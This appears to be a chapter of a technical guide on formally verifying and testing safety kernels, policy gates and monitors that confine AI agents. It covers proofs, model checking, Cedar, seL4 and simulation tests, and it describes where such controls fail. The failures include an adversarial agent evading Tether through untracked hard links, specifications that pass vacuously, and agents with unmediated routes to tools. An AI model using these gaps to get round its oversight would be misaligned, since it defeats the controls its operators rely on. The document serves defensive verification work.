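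The proof covers the code that runs in the product, which the Z3 theorem alone could not do. But "permit" here means only that the client may contact the kernel, which still has to decide whether to allow the agent's action. The paper's abstract describes a proof of the "production Rust decision function", which a reader could easily take to mean the code that applies the firm's rules. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* states in its limitations that policy evaluation, token signing and verification, and the logic of the tamper-evident log are tested, not proved.

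The function has only twelve possible inputs, so an ordinary test can try them all, and the product includes such a test for use where Kani isn't installed. The proof therefore adds little to a complete test of this function. The researchers present it as a pattern for larger functions and say they don't know how far it will scale. The two facts the function receives also come from unproved code that reads a clock and a lock. The paper lists as open work whether the breaker still receives correct information about the kernel under heavy load. As the paper words them, all four properties restrict when a permit may occur, so a breaker that refused every request would also satisfy them.

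### One approval and two requests

Under C5, each payment approval works at most once. Checking one decision at a time cannot establish this, because a violation takes at least two decisions.

Let $u$ be 0 while an approval is unused and 1 once the approval store has marked it as used. Let $p$ be the number of times the kernel has answered "permit" based on that approval. Suppose the kernel checks and marks the approval in a single step that nothing can interrupt. If $u = 0$, the kernel sets $u$ to 1 and answers "permit", which raises $p$ by one. If $u = 1$, it refuses, and neither number changes.

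The firm wants to know that $p \leq 1$ at all times. A proof by induction shows that a statement is true at the start and that every step keeps it true. Using $p \leq 1$ itself as the statement doesn't work. A state with $p = 1$ and $u = 0$ satisfies it, yet the next request would raise $p$ to 2. The system never enters that state, but the proof has to explain why. The engineer therefore proves something stronger:

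$$p = u$$

Both $p$ and $u$ start at 0. Suppose they are equal before some step. If both are 0, a request for this approval raises both to 1. If both are 1, the kernel refuses the request and both stay at 1. No other step changes either number. So $p = u$ after every step, and since $u$ never exceeds 1, neither does $p$. This holds for any number of requests in any order. To conclude that the firm pays at most once, the engineer must also assume that nobody resets the mark and that the gateway sends only one payment for each "permit".

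Now suppose a programmer splits the step in two. A request first checks that the approval is unused, and a moment later the system marks the approval and pays. Two requests, A and B, arrive for the same approval, perhaps because the agent tried again after a delay. Write $A_1$ for A's check and $A_2$ for its marking and payment, and do the same for B. If a check finds the approval already used, the later step does nothing. Each request takes its own steps in order, which leaves six ways to interleave them:

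- $A_1 A_2 B_1 B_2$ and $B_1 B_2 A_1 A_2$ pay once, because one request finishes before the other checks.
- $A_1 B_1 A_2 B_2$, $A_1 B_1 B_2 A_2$, $B_1 A_1 A_2 B_2$ and $B_1 A_1 B_2 A_2$ pay twice, because both requests check before either one marks the approval.

A model checker explores these orders automatically. When it finds a violation, it returns the sequence of steps that led there, called a trace:

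| Step | Event | Approval | Payments made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | Unused | 0 |
| 1 | A checks and finds the approval unused | Unused | 0 |
| 2 | B checks and finds the approval unused | Unused | 0 |
| 3 | The system marks the approval and pays for A | Used | 1 |
| 4 | The system marks the approval and pays for B | Used | 2 |

The induction fails at step 4, where $p$ rises to 2 while $u$ stays at 1.

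Four of the six possible orders lead to a double payment, but how often double requests cause one depends on timing. If the check and the marking are a millisecond apart and requests usually arrive seconds apart, the firm could test for months without seeing the fault. A model checker checks every possible order regardless of timing, so it finds the fault at once.

A common repair is a database command that marks the approval as used only if it is still unused, and reports whether it succeeded. The firm should record next to its proof of C5 that checking and marking happen in one step, because the proof depends on this. The *Agenra* proofs cover only one call at a time, so they assume this kind of fault doesn't occur.

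### Searching a state machine

Two requests are easy to check by hand, but the number of possible orders grows quickly. Three requests can interleave in 90 ways, 72 of which lead to at least two payments, and ten can interleave in about 2.4 quadrillion. A model checker can handle this because it records states instead of orders, and many orders lead to the same state. In the split design, each request is waiting, cleared to pay, refused or paid, so ten requests give at most $4^{10}$ combinations, or about a million states.

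A state search takes a model of the system's states and steps, and a set of properties that every state should satisfy. It returns either a trace like the one above or a report that it found no violation. That report is a complete proof for the model only if the search reached every state the model allows.

He and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, searched a model of their continuity kernel, the component that decides which proposed changes to an agent's stored memory, plans and policies take effect. The model included an honest and a hostile proposer, outdated requests, missing evidence and transfers of control between writers. The search followed every sequence of up to seven steps from one initial state. It reached 2,808,230 states through 5,526,474 state-changing transitions and found no violation.

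The search stopped after seven steps, when the number of new states was still growing about fivefold with each step. About 81% of the states it found first appeared at the seventh step. It checked those states for violations but did not explore beyond them, so it would have missed any fault that takes eight or more steps to appear. The clinical benchmark, by contrast, established the right answers for its small state machines by searching each one to a depth greater than the longest distance between its states, which left nothing unexplored.

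The continuity kernel accepts each effect identifier at most once, a property that resembles C5. He and Yu also give a short written proof of this for runs of any length. Both the proof and the searched model assume that the database checks and installs each change in a single uninterrupted step, so neither could reveal the double payment in the split design. He and Yu say that database faults and crashes in the middle of a write are outside the model. They also warn that accepting an effect once does not ensure that it happens once, because a faulty connection to an outside service may repeat the action.

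### Proofs for sequences of any length

A proof by induction can cover sequences with any number of steps. People can write the proof in a language like Lean, where a program checks every inference. If the proof passes, the property holds for every sequence the model allows.

*Tether* applies this to a monitor for agents that run shell commands. Tether runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system and infers what the command did from its requests to the operating system. It describes this using eleven abstract actions, such as reading, copying and uploading, and keeps the command's changes only if the policy permits every action. Every file is labelled Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in increasing order of confidentiality.

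One of Tether's seven proved invariants is that Secret data never enters the agent's context, the text the language model works from. Let $T$ be the highest label on any data that has entered the context so far, and $\ell$ the label of a file the agent wants to read. After an allowed read, the new value is

$$T' = \max(T, \ell).$$

Suppose $T$ is at most Sensitive. The policy denies reads of Secret files, so $\ell$ is also at most Sensitive, and therefore so is $T'$. The same rule applies to data arriving over the network. The other nine actions leave $T$ unchanged, so the property holds after every step. The full invariant also covers the data, whatever its current label, so the proof must rule out sequences in which Secret data loses its label before it reaches the agent.

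The researchers used a language model to search for either a proof of each property or a sequence of actions that breaks it. Lean checks the model's output, so nobody has to trust the model. If the model finds neither in the time available, the property remains undecided. All seven invariants have proofs for the 24-rule policy in the paper's experiments. Two of these invariants are that Secret data never reaches a host outside the local network and that the agent cannot gain extra privileges after reading untrusted material.

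These theorems are about abstract actions. The program that infers those actions from system activity is in the trusted base, along with the operating system, the tracing software and the network proxy. In early attack tests, an adversarial agent succeeded in 40% of attempts, partly because the inference program did not track hard links, which give one file a second name. A proof about abstract actions cannot expose such a gap, because the missed action never appears in the sequence it covers. After two rounds of repairs, no attacks succeeded, though the tests used one attacking model and ten tasks.

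A policy that denied everything would also satisfy all seven invariants, so whether the real policy allows useful work has to be measured. In replays of 1,590 harmless agent sessions, Tether wrongly blocked 74, or 4.7%. In 17 of those, the agent had run a command, such as a search of the whole disk, that opened confidential files even if the agent had no use for their contents.

### Containment verification

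Tether's invariants concern a policy. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove properties of the software that carries out a policy. This software is an agent framework, which receives a language model's choices and turns them into actions.

The framework accepts only typed actions, structured values from a fixed list of forms, such as "read the file at this path". The proof represents the language model as a havoc oracle, a procedure with no code that may return any value of the right type. The proof must show that the framework obeys its policy for every action the procedure could return, in every order. The result therefore doesn't depend on how developers trained the model, how capable it is or what an attacker has told it.

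The proof compares an abstract model $M$, which describes safe behaviour in simple terms, with an implementation model $I$, which describes in detail how the framework operates. Both models take the same actions. When a model in state $s$ receives action $a$, it produces an event $e$, such as a file read or a refusal, and moves to state $s'$. The policies $\Pi_M$ and $\Pi_I$ define which of these steps are acceptable. A relation $\mathcal{R}$ pairs abstract states with the detailed states they represent, and a relation $\mathcal{Q}$ does the same for events.

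The implementation refines the abstract model if three conditions hold:

- **R1, start.** The two initial states correspond: $(s_M^0, s_I^0) \in \mathcal{R}$.
- **R2, step.** Whenever $(s_M, s_I) \in \mathcal{R}$ and the implementation can take a step with action $a$, event $e_I$ and new state $s_I'$, the abstract model can take a step with the same action, some event $e_M$ and some new state $s_M'$, such that $(s_M', s_I') \in \mathcal{R}$ and $(e_M, e_I) \in \mathcal{Q}$.
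- **R3, safety.** In every such pair of steps, if the abstract step obeys $\Pi_M$, then the implementation's step obeys $\Pi_I$.

For example, the abstract model for C5 could be a set of unused approvals, with each payment removing one. The implementation keeps approvals in a database and marks the used ones, and $\mathcal{R}$ holds when the set contains exactly the unmarked approvals. If checking and marking are one step, every payment in the implementation matches a removal in the abstract model. In the split design, B's payment uses an approval that is no longer in the set. The abstract model has no matching step, so the proof fails at R2.

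The theorem states that if R1 to R3 hold and the abstract model satisfies $\Pi_M$ at every step for every possible sequence of actions, then the implementation satisfies $\Pi_I$ at every step, whatever chooses the actions. The proof starts with an arbitrary run of the implementation. R1 gives a corresponding starting state in the abstract model, and R2 gives a matching abstract step for each step of the run. Together these form an abstract run with exactly the same actions. Every step of the abstract run satisfies $\Pi_M$ by assumption, so by R3 the matching step of the implementation satisfies $\Pi_I$.

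A corollary extends this from modelled events to real effects if we also assume that every effect the deployed system can have on the outside world corresponds to an event in the model. This assumption is complete mediation again, and the theorem does not prove it.

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal agent framework. They wrote the models and proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and covered an interface with four kinds of action. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. Dafny confirmed the proof that the framework's main loop obeys all three rules for every sequence of actions. Moon and Varshney believe this is the first deductive verification of an agent framework.

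The result has a substantial trusted base:

- the policy $\Pi_I$ and the two relations, which people must read to be sure they mean what they should
- the assumption of complete mediation
- the Dafny verifier and the compiler that turns Dafny into Python
- the small program that converts the language model's text into typed actions.

The trusted base does not include the language model, its training or its prompts. The theorem covers the implementation model, not the running Python program, and it leaves out simultaneous operations, timing and hardware faults. Moon and Varshney compare this to how the proof of seL4, an earlier verified operating-system kernel, excludes hardware faults. For the office firm, the omission of simultaneous operations matters most, because the double payment depends on them.

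The guarantee is also more useful when the list of allowed actions is narrow. If one of those actions were "run any shell command", the theorem would still hold, but it would establish almost nothing about what the command did. The office agent's structured payment tool suits the method much better.

### How a proof can succeed and mean nothing

Moon and Varshney built a pipeline in which language models write the abstract model, the implementation model and the proof, so they did not write all the specifications by hand. A language model that sees the program while it writes the specification might just describe what the program does, and the program would then satisfy its specification whatever its faults. The pipeline therefore has an information barrier. The step that writes the safety property receives a description of the interface and a template, but not the program.

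Three automatic checks follow:

- **Resolution.** The Dafny files must be well formed and pass type checking within thirty seconds.
- **Vacuity.** The pipeline strips the proof of its contents and reduces its central invariant to a triviality. Verification must now fail. If it still succeeds, the specification demands too little.
- **Discrimination.** A language model plants a plausible error in the proof file, and verification must fail again.

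The researchers ran the pipeline on two agents, each with and without the barrier. Every specification passed all three checks, and Dafny confirmed every final proof. However, the important part of one specification was vacuous.

The agent in that case searches a collection of documents and may read only those on an approved list. The template had no field for documents. It had a list of tool calls and a list of approved tools, with the property that every recorded call is on the approved list. If $L$ is the list of recorded calls, the property is

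$$\forall i < |L|:\ L_i \in \text{Approved}.$$

With the barrier in place, the language model recorded document reads in the field for tool calls, so the proof had to show that every document was on the approved list. Without the barrier, the language model could see that the program kept its documents in a separate field, and it left the list of tool calls empty throughout. An empty list has no entries to check, so the property was true in every state, and the proof did not restrict which documents the agent could read.

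The three checks missed this because they altered the general machinery of the proof, which was sound. They did not test whether each safety property ever applied to anything. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that every list in a safety property is non-empty in at least one reachable state.

The office firm can do the same for its own claims by looking for an example of success alongside each proof. For C7, an engineer would use the model checker to search for a run in which two different managers approve a payment of €6,000 and the payment goes out. If no such run exists, the proof of C7 may hold only because large payments never go out in the model. This check takes little extra work, because the solver or model checker that searches for violations can also search for successes. Anyone judging a proof made by others should ask to see the successful examples.

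### The cost of a proof

The smaller proofs can be checked quickly. Z3 needed milliseconds for each clinical rule set, and the continuity kernel's search took a few minutes on one computer. Dafny checked each part of the PocketFlow proof in under three seconds, although the language models used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (fragments of text) in each run of the pipeline. Proofs that cover a complete system in detail take far more effort.

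In the largest recent example, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small operating system used for teaching, rather than an agent kernel. xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The proof is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, or roughly 240 lines for each line of code. AI agents wrote most of the proof. The project took 102 days, including building the verification framework.

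The main theorem specifies what output a user can see. If the user types a command to print "hello world", for example, the system can output only "hello world" or one of a list of specified errors. This holds however eight processor cores interleave their work, and also after power failures. The project also found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

Rocq checks the 1.6 million lines, so nobody has to read them, though people still have to read the theorem and the model of the hardware. AI has made the proof far less work to write, but people have to decide what to prove, and much of the human effort went into design. Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the overall method and helped design the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents came to about three times the length of their paper.

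The ratio of 240 to 1 is probably too high for the office kernel. The xv6 proof follows the processor through steps smaller than a single instruction, whereas the office kernel's decision function reads one message and returns one answer. The kernel's approval store is harder to verify because several requests can use it at once.

Even a proof on this scale relies on the Rocq checker and on the model of the hardware. The project found a bug in the existing formal description of the processor on which that model is based, so even a model that many people depend on can be wrong. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the system will ever produce any output, and a machine that produced none would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that running xv6 in an emulator and typing the command is enough to show that it responds.

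The theorem also omits non-interference, the property that one program cannot learn anything about another program's data. Proofs of C1 to C7 would leave a similar gap at the office firm, because they would not cover what the agent learns from the wording of a refusal.

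## Checking that the running code matches what was proved

Dafny checked a model of PocketFlow's main loop, and Z3 checked a formula. The office firm pays its invoices with a program that somebody compiled, installed, configured and perhaps edited recently. A proof about a model supports a claim about that program only while the two match, and they can differ in five places.

| Where they come apart | Example in the office system | Check |
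|---|---|---|
| The model simplifies the code | The model has no largest number, but the program's totals start again from zero | Refinement down to the code, or differential testing |
| A compiler or translator introduces a fault | The machine code omits a check that the source contains | Verified compilation, or output that people can review |
| Libraries and other surrounding code do not work as the proof assumes | The database loses its record of used approvals in a crash | Tests aimed at each assumption |
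| The installed configuration differs | The proof covers a fail-closed gateway, but someone has set it to fail open | Comparing the running settings with the proof's conditions |
| The code changes after the proof | A programmer restores the exception for known suppliers | Repeating the proof and tying it to a build |

### Proof down to the machine code

Refinement can link a design to a more detailed model and then to the source code. The developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel did this for about 8,700 lines of C. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (Zhao, 2015) reports that they found 160 bugs in that code, 16 through testing and 144 during verification. A proof of the design alone would not have exposed the 144 bugs found during verification.

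When Zhao wrote, even the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying secure products, did not require this much. Developers had to use formal methods for the requirements and the high-level design, but they usually showed only informally that the code matched the low-level design.

On some types of processor, the seL4 proof goes a step further. An automatic tool proves that the compiled machine code matches the C, so nobody has to trust the compiler, provided that people build the kernel with the right settings. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs still take for granted:

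- The hand-written assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on ARM processors).
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, loads the kernel into the right starting state.
- People have identified every condition under which the kernel can rely on its own view of memory. The proof checker does not confirm that their list is complete.
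- Devices that write directly to memory are either absent or well behaved.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape. The project knows that this is false, and the proof does not cover leaks through timing.

The project also assumes that its proof checker is right, but considers the assumptions above much more likely to cause trouble. If the office firm ran its kernel on seL4, it would have to make all the same assumptions. The one about devices would matter a good deal, because a faulty network card with direct access to memory could overwrite the kernel's records without going through seL4.

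A proof also applies only to certain configurations. For this reason, Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 is not the same as having a verified kernel. Similarly, the fail-closed theorem in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* would still be valid, but would not apply, if a firm installed the product with the gate set to fail open.

### Bugs around verified code

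Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for places where such assumptions fail. Over more than eight months, they reviewed and tested three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several servers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols the servers use to coordinate.

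Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. (The paper's text mentions four tool bugs at one point, but it describes only three, and the total of 16 requires three.)

Verdi's shim layer used line breaks to separate commands. If a client sent a key containing a line break, the server treated the rest of the key as another command. The verified code then handled both commands correctly, although the client had issued only one. The office gateway would have the same fault if it passed payee names to the kernel as plain text, with a line break between requests.

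Another Verdi bug appeared when a server restarted after a crash. If the operating system returned a temporary error, such as too many open files, when the server tried to open its saved data, the server continued as if no saved data existed. It could then answer requests as though nothing had happened before the crash. An approval store with this fault would restart without its record of which approvals had been used, and the firm could pay an invoice twice despite a sound proof of C5.

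Verdi also crashed in code that its tools had generated from a verified function. The function called itself once for each entry in a list, and it ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover memory use. Verified compilers still need testing too. Fonseca and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert, a verified compiler.

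Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs could make a server crash or hang, which a fail-closed gateway is designed to handle. But five of the eleven could produce incorrect results, and failing closed doesn't protect against a wrong answer that the gateway can read.

Bugs in the verification tools can cause a false report that a proof succeeded. When the prover crashed, IronFleet's build program accepted any program, even one that asserted something plainly false. The package also included incompatible libraries that made the prover crash, so a developer could get a false success without doing anything unusual. Fonseca and colleagues recommend giving the tools something false and confirming that they reject it.

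One of the specification bugs resembles C5. The researchers changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer ignored duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification did not require each request to take effect only once. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug because their definition of correctness did not include that requirement.

These were research prototypes, and three systems are a small sample. Still, the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs, although the researchers caution against comparing totals because those systems have many more features. The bugs outside the proofs were concentrated in interfaces of a few hundred lines, so those interfaces are a good target for tests. The researchers built tools that run checks such as duplicating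 messages, interrupting disk writes and returning false errors. These tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations*, a more recent account from a company that sells testing, describes a similar gap in programs based on the formally specified protocol Raft.

### Cedar's model and its production code

Cedar is an open-source language for access rules, developed at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its engine receives a request, a set of rules and some data, and returns Allow or Deny. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cedar's developers combined proof with testing.

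The Cedar team wrote the main components of its engine twice, as a short model in Lean and as a full program in Rust. They proved properties of the model and then used differential testing, which gives two versions of a program the same inputs and looks for different outputs. They had considered proving the production Rust code directly, but judged that the available tools could not handle enough of the language. They could also have written the engine in Lean and compiled it to C, but Lean has few programmers and libraries, and the generated C is hard to debug. The cryptography library EverCrypt reduces the debugging problem with a special compiler that produces readable C.

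The model has 1,673 lines, against 15,693 for the production code. Its central rule returns Allow exactly when at least one permitting rule is satisfied and no forbidding rule is. The team proved seven properties:

1. If any forbidding rule is satisfied, the answer is Deny.
2. If no permitting rule is satisfied, the answer is Deny.
3. If the answer is Allow, some permitting rule was satisfied.
4. The order of the rules, and any duplicates, do not affect the answer.
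5. To save time, the engine can select only the rules relevant to a request without changing the answer.
6. If the validator, a separate checking program, accepts a rule, evaluating that rule never produces a type error, such as using a name where the rule needs a number.
7. Every function finishes.

The second and third properties are equivalent, since the only answers are Allow and Deny, and both correspond to the office firm's C1. The first is close to C2 but differs from it when evaluating a rule produces an error, because Cedar then ignores that rule. Suppose a rule forbids payments to accounts that changed within the past week, and a new supplier's record has no date of last change. Cedar would ignore the rule and could allow the payment. The theorem would still be true, because an ignored rule does not count as satisfied.

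The validator is meant to prevent this. It checks the rules against a schema, which describes the data each record must contain. Its guarantee applies to requests that fit the schema, so the office firm would have to keep its records in the required form. The firm would also have to choose to run the validator, because it is optional.

The proofs have 5,714 lines, about 3.4 for each line of the model, whereas the xv6 proof needed about 240 lines for each line of code. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, all in the validator. One could make it run forever, and the team found the other three while trying to prove the sixth property.

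### Generating inputs for both versions

Differential testing extends a proof only to the inputs tested. Let $M(x)$ be the model's answer to input $x$, $P(x)$ the production program's answer, $\varphi$ a property proved of the model and $T$ the set of inputs tested. If the two versions always agree during the tests, then

$$\big[\forall x:\ \varphi(x, M(x))\big] \land \big[\forall x \in T:\ P(x) = M(x)\big] \ \Rightarrow\ \forall x \in T:\ \varphi(x, P(x)).$$

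The proof places no constraint on the program's answer to any other input, so the method depends on choosing $T$ well.

Cedar's type-directed generator creates test inputs in order, so that each fits the ones before it. For the office firm, it might first create a schema in which every account has a number for the days since its last change, then several accounts with such numbers, and finally rules and requests that refer to those accounts. If rules, data and requests were generated independently, a rule might refer to an account's credit limit when no account has one, and most tests would end in an error before reaching the main logic.

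Rules that always fit the schema do not exercise the error-handling code, so the team wrote a second generator whose conditions can contain type errors. They kept the first, type-directed generator as well because it reached more of the main logic and found bugs faster. They had hoped the second would be sufficient by itself, since the testing software favours inputs that reach code it has not yet run.

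Running every line of code was not enough either. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions from the type-directed generator were just "true" or "false". The team added a generator that builds more varied expressions, and only 9.7% of its Boolean expressions were just "true" or "false".

In 2024 the team tested each target for six hours a day, usually on millions of inputs. The model takes a median of 6 microseconds per decision and the Rust code 10, so running both takes little time. Where no model existed, the team tested properties of the Rust code directly. For example, printing a rule as text and reading it back should produce the same rule.

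The tests found 21 bugs:

| Target | What the tests compared | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Authorizer, which makes the decision | Rust code and Lean model | 6 |
| Validator | Rust code and Lean model | 4 |
| Parser, which reads the text of rules | A rule before and after printing and reading | 6 |
| Formatter, which lays out the text | A rule before and after printing, formatting and reading | 2 |
| Validator's guarantee | Accepted rules and whether they produced type errors | 3 |

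Four of the six authorizer bugs concerned internet addresses. In one, the Rust code accepted addresses containing octal numbers and the model did not. The number 010 means eight in octal but ten in decimal, so two programs could read the same address differently and apply a rule to different machines. In another, the error was in the model, which rejected a valid form of address. When the code and the model disagree, people still have to work out whether one or both need fixing.

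Eight of the 21 bugs were in the parser and formatter, which had no Lean model. The proofs start from an already parsed rule, so if the parser misreads the firm's text, the engine can correctly enforce a different rule from the one the firm wrote.

The tests also missed nine bugs that the team later found in other ways. Three needed inputs that the generators did not produce or were very unlikely to produce. One of these was a mistake in the Rust version of "in", the operation that checks, for example, whether a user belongs to a team. This kind of mistake could give the wrong people access, and proofs about the model could not reveal it. Three other bugs involved malformed rules or schemas, which the generators did not systematically create, and the last three were in functions that the tests did not call.

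Longer runs make a rare input more likely to turn up, but no number of runs will find a bug if the generator can never produce the input that triggers it.

### Cedar in 2026 and its use for agents

Cedar's developers still use this method. In the talk *Verifying Cedar Policy’s correctness with property-based and differential response testing*, Käldström (2026), one of Cedar's maintainers, describes nightly runs of about 12 hours with new data each time. The team releases a version only if the tests pass, and a new feature stays experimental until it has a Lean model and both kinds of test. The saved test cases have also helped developers write a second version of the engine in Go. Käldström repeats the 2024 totals of 21 bugs found and nine missed rather than giving a new count.

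The proofs now cover more of Cedar. AWS has tools that translate rules into formulas and use a solver to check properties such as whether a set of rules denies every request. In 2024 the Lean model of this translation was unfinished. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports a verified version of the translation, along with proofs for five analyses that an AWS service uses. The solver is still in the trusted base, and AWS still uses differential testing to compare the service's production code with the models.

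*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes an alternative that generates the enforcement code from the specification. A proof then shows that the two match, so nobody has to rely on testing a sample of inputs. The paper acknowledges that this also moves trust elsewhere rather than eliminating it, and that its rule language can express less than Cedar's. The approach might suit the office kernel, whose rules are simple.

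Cedar already controls tool calls by AI agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service, released in March 2026, in which a gateway intercepts an agent's tool calls and Cedar rules determine which may run. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the gateway blocks everything by default and checks all tool traffic routed through it. The proofs and tests of Cedar are evidence about its decisions on that traffic, but they do not show whether an agent has another route to its tools.

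They also don't cover the records behind a decision. Cedar has no operations that store state, so it cannot mark an approval as used or keep a running total of payments. The office firm would need other software to keep these records and supply them to Cedar, and C5 would depend on that software.

AWS also lets administrators describe rules in ordinary language, which a language model translates into Cedar. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a similar process to turn an agent's instructions and tool descriptions into rules. In both cases, automatic checks can reject a rule that refers to a missing tool or contains contradictory conditions. A rule with a limit of €50,000 instead of €5,000 could pass those checks, so someone who knows what the firm wants still has to read the rules.

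### Moving a kernel from Python to Rust

Differential testing can also compare an old program with its replacement. ARYA Labs first wrote its safety kernel in Python and then rewrote it in Rust. Before switching, it sent 1,000 generated requests to both versions, using the same signing key and fixing the clock and the random values. It then compared the signed outputs byte by byte, leaving out four fields: a one-time number, two time values and an identifier. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* reports that all 1,000 outputs matched. Both versions also rejected 17 kinds of attack with the same codes and reasons.

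This was good evidence that the new kernel behaved like the old one on those requests, but weaker evidence that either was correct, because the Python kernel was not a proved model and a faithful copy would reproduce any mistakes in it.

After the switch, ARYA Labs began replaying its full set of test requests every day against the deployed Rust kernel and the separate Python program that holds some of its policy. The first run found nine divergences, which a check on proposed code changes had missed because it tried only a sample of the requests. If such a check tried one request in ten, it would have a 90% chance of missing a difference that appears in only one request.

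The nine included differences in the kernel's decisions, the reasons it gave for them, the order of its checks, and how it handled repeated registrations and malformed requests. A difference only in the reason may be harmless. A different decision could let a forbidden action run, but the paper does not report how many of the nine involved decisions. It does report that developers investigated each one, and that the possible causes included outdated test expectations and real faults in the Rust code.

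The paper reports a test set of 1,000 requests before the switch, then describes the set in the daily replay as "now grown to 570". These may be two different sets, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the replay repeated any of the original 1,000 requests, or whether any of those later failed to match.

The replay ran staged requests through the deployed software. Because the requests were staged, it is still a simulation test under the office firm's grades, although very little of the real setup was replaced.

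### Checking recorded decisions and the installed build

Trace checking tests decisions the system has already made. The office firm could take each entry in its audit log, give the model the same request, rules and records, and compare the model's output with the kernel's decision. It could also check sequences of decisions, because two permits based on one approval would show that the double-payment fault had occurred, even if each decision looked correct by itself.

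ARYA Labs designed its log for such checks. The kernel signs an entry for every action it allows, and an outsider with the rules and the request can work out what the decision should have been. Because the log records only allowed actions, the check can reveal a wrong permit but not a wrong refusal. It also misses actions that never reached the kernel, and it finds a wrong permit only after the kernel has issued it.

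The remaining problem is that later changes to the code may stop it matching what was proved. Cedar's proofs take about three minutes to check, so developers can recheck them after every change. They also test each change immediately on a reduced set of inputs saved from the long random test runs, which has caught bugs before the daily run could.

Repeating the proofs is useful only if the firm runs the version they cover. ARYA Labs links each published kernel to the source code it came from and records the kernel's digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. A background program compares the digest of the running kernel with the one in a signed release record and raises an alert if they differ. A match shows that the firm is running the published build, which may still contain faults.

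The office firm could record the source version, compiler settings, configuration and digest beside each proof. If the digest of the running kernel changed, the firm would treat the proof as out of date until someone repeated it for the new build. The configuration needs a separate check, because switching the gateway from fail-closed to fail-open may not change the program file or its digest.

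## Testing in simulation

Proofs and differential tests mostly cover one component at a time. The firm has to run the assembled office system to find out what it does when the kernel crashes or someone forges an approval. To avoid risking its own money, the firm can connect the real kernel, gateway and approval store to a simulated bank, send requests through them and count the payments that arrive.

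### Designing the test

The claim being tested determines which parts of the system can be simulated. A test of C3, the fail-closed claim, needs the real gateway, but a script can replace the agent because the gateway receives the same message from either.

The firm then has to choose its requests, since there are far too many possible ones to try. Self-driving cars pose the same problem in a more extreme form. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, review the use of coverage criteria, which are rules for deciding which inputs to test and when to stop. For a payment, the firm might distinguish:

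- four states of the approval: valid, missing, already used, or for a different account
- three values of the day's total after the payment: below the limit, exactly at it, or above it
- two positions of the stop switch
- three conditions of the kernel: working, unreachable, or returning unreadable answers.

There are $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 3 = 72$ combinations. Only two should lead to a payment. Both have a valid approval, the switch off and a working kernel, with the total below the limit in one and at the limit in the other.

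A gateway that had lost its connection to the bank would therefore pass 70 of the 72 tests, so the firm must include requests that should succeed. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports tests of four versions of an agent runtime, the software that carries out an agent's actions. Each version received 1,000 ordinary requests on each of two computers, and every request succeeded. So when a version blocked an unauthorised action in a later trial, it was not simply blocking everything.

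Hostile requests should include some that are nearly legitimate. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gateway that accepts only a signed, single-use permission for one exact action. In one test, a scripted agent obtained a valid permission and then tried to use it on a different target. The gateway refused the request without using up the permission. The equivalent at the office firm is a payment whose account number changes after the manager approves it.

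The firm should define a failure by what reaches the bank, because a faulty gateway might pay even when the kernel's log reads "refused". The imitation bank should therefore keep its own list of payments, since this test needs a separate record, as a test of C4 does. Xu's target system kept such a list. In 170 trials of a runtime without part of its record-keeping, the target carried out the action every time, but the runtime never had a final record of it. He and Yu count each stage separately, from the decision to authorise an action through to the change at the target, so that nobody can mistake an authorised action for a completed one.

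Finally, the firm records the versions of the kernel, the rules, the configuration, the stand-ins and the language model. The language model's version can be difficult to establish. Xu notes that the names the study used to call two language models do not prove which revision answered. The firm should also record any test that did not run. Xu and Yu set up their tests to fail if a required component is missing, because a test program that silently skips such tests could report no failures after checking very little.

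### What each stand-in rules out

Every stand-in makes the test easier to run and removes support for some claim.

| Stand-in | Example in the office test | What the test can no longer support |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A script sends prepared proposals | How often the real agent proposes something harmful, or whether it would find another route after a refusal (part of C4) |
| Tools | An imitation bank | That the real bank pays only once for each approval if the gateway has to resend a payment (part of C5) |
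| Users | A program enters the managers' approvals | That two people really approve each large payment (C7), or that someone would use the stop switch in time |
| Attacker | A fixed list of attacks | That other attacks would fail, whichever claim they target |
| Infrastructure | One computer with no outside network | That the installed system has no other route to the bank (C4), or remains fail-closed under heavy load (C3) |

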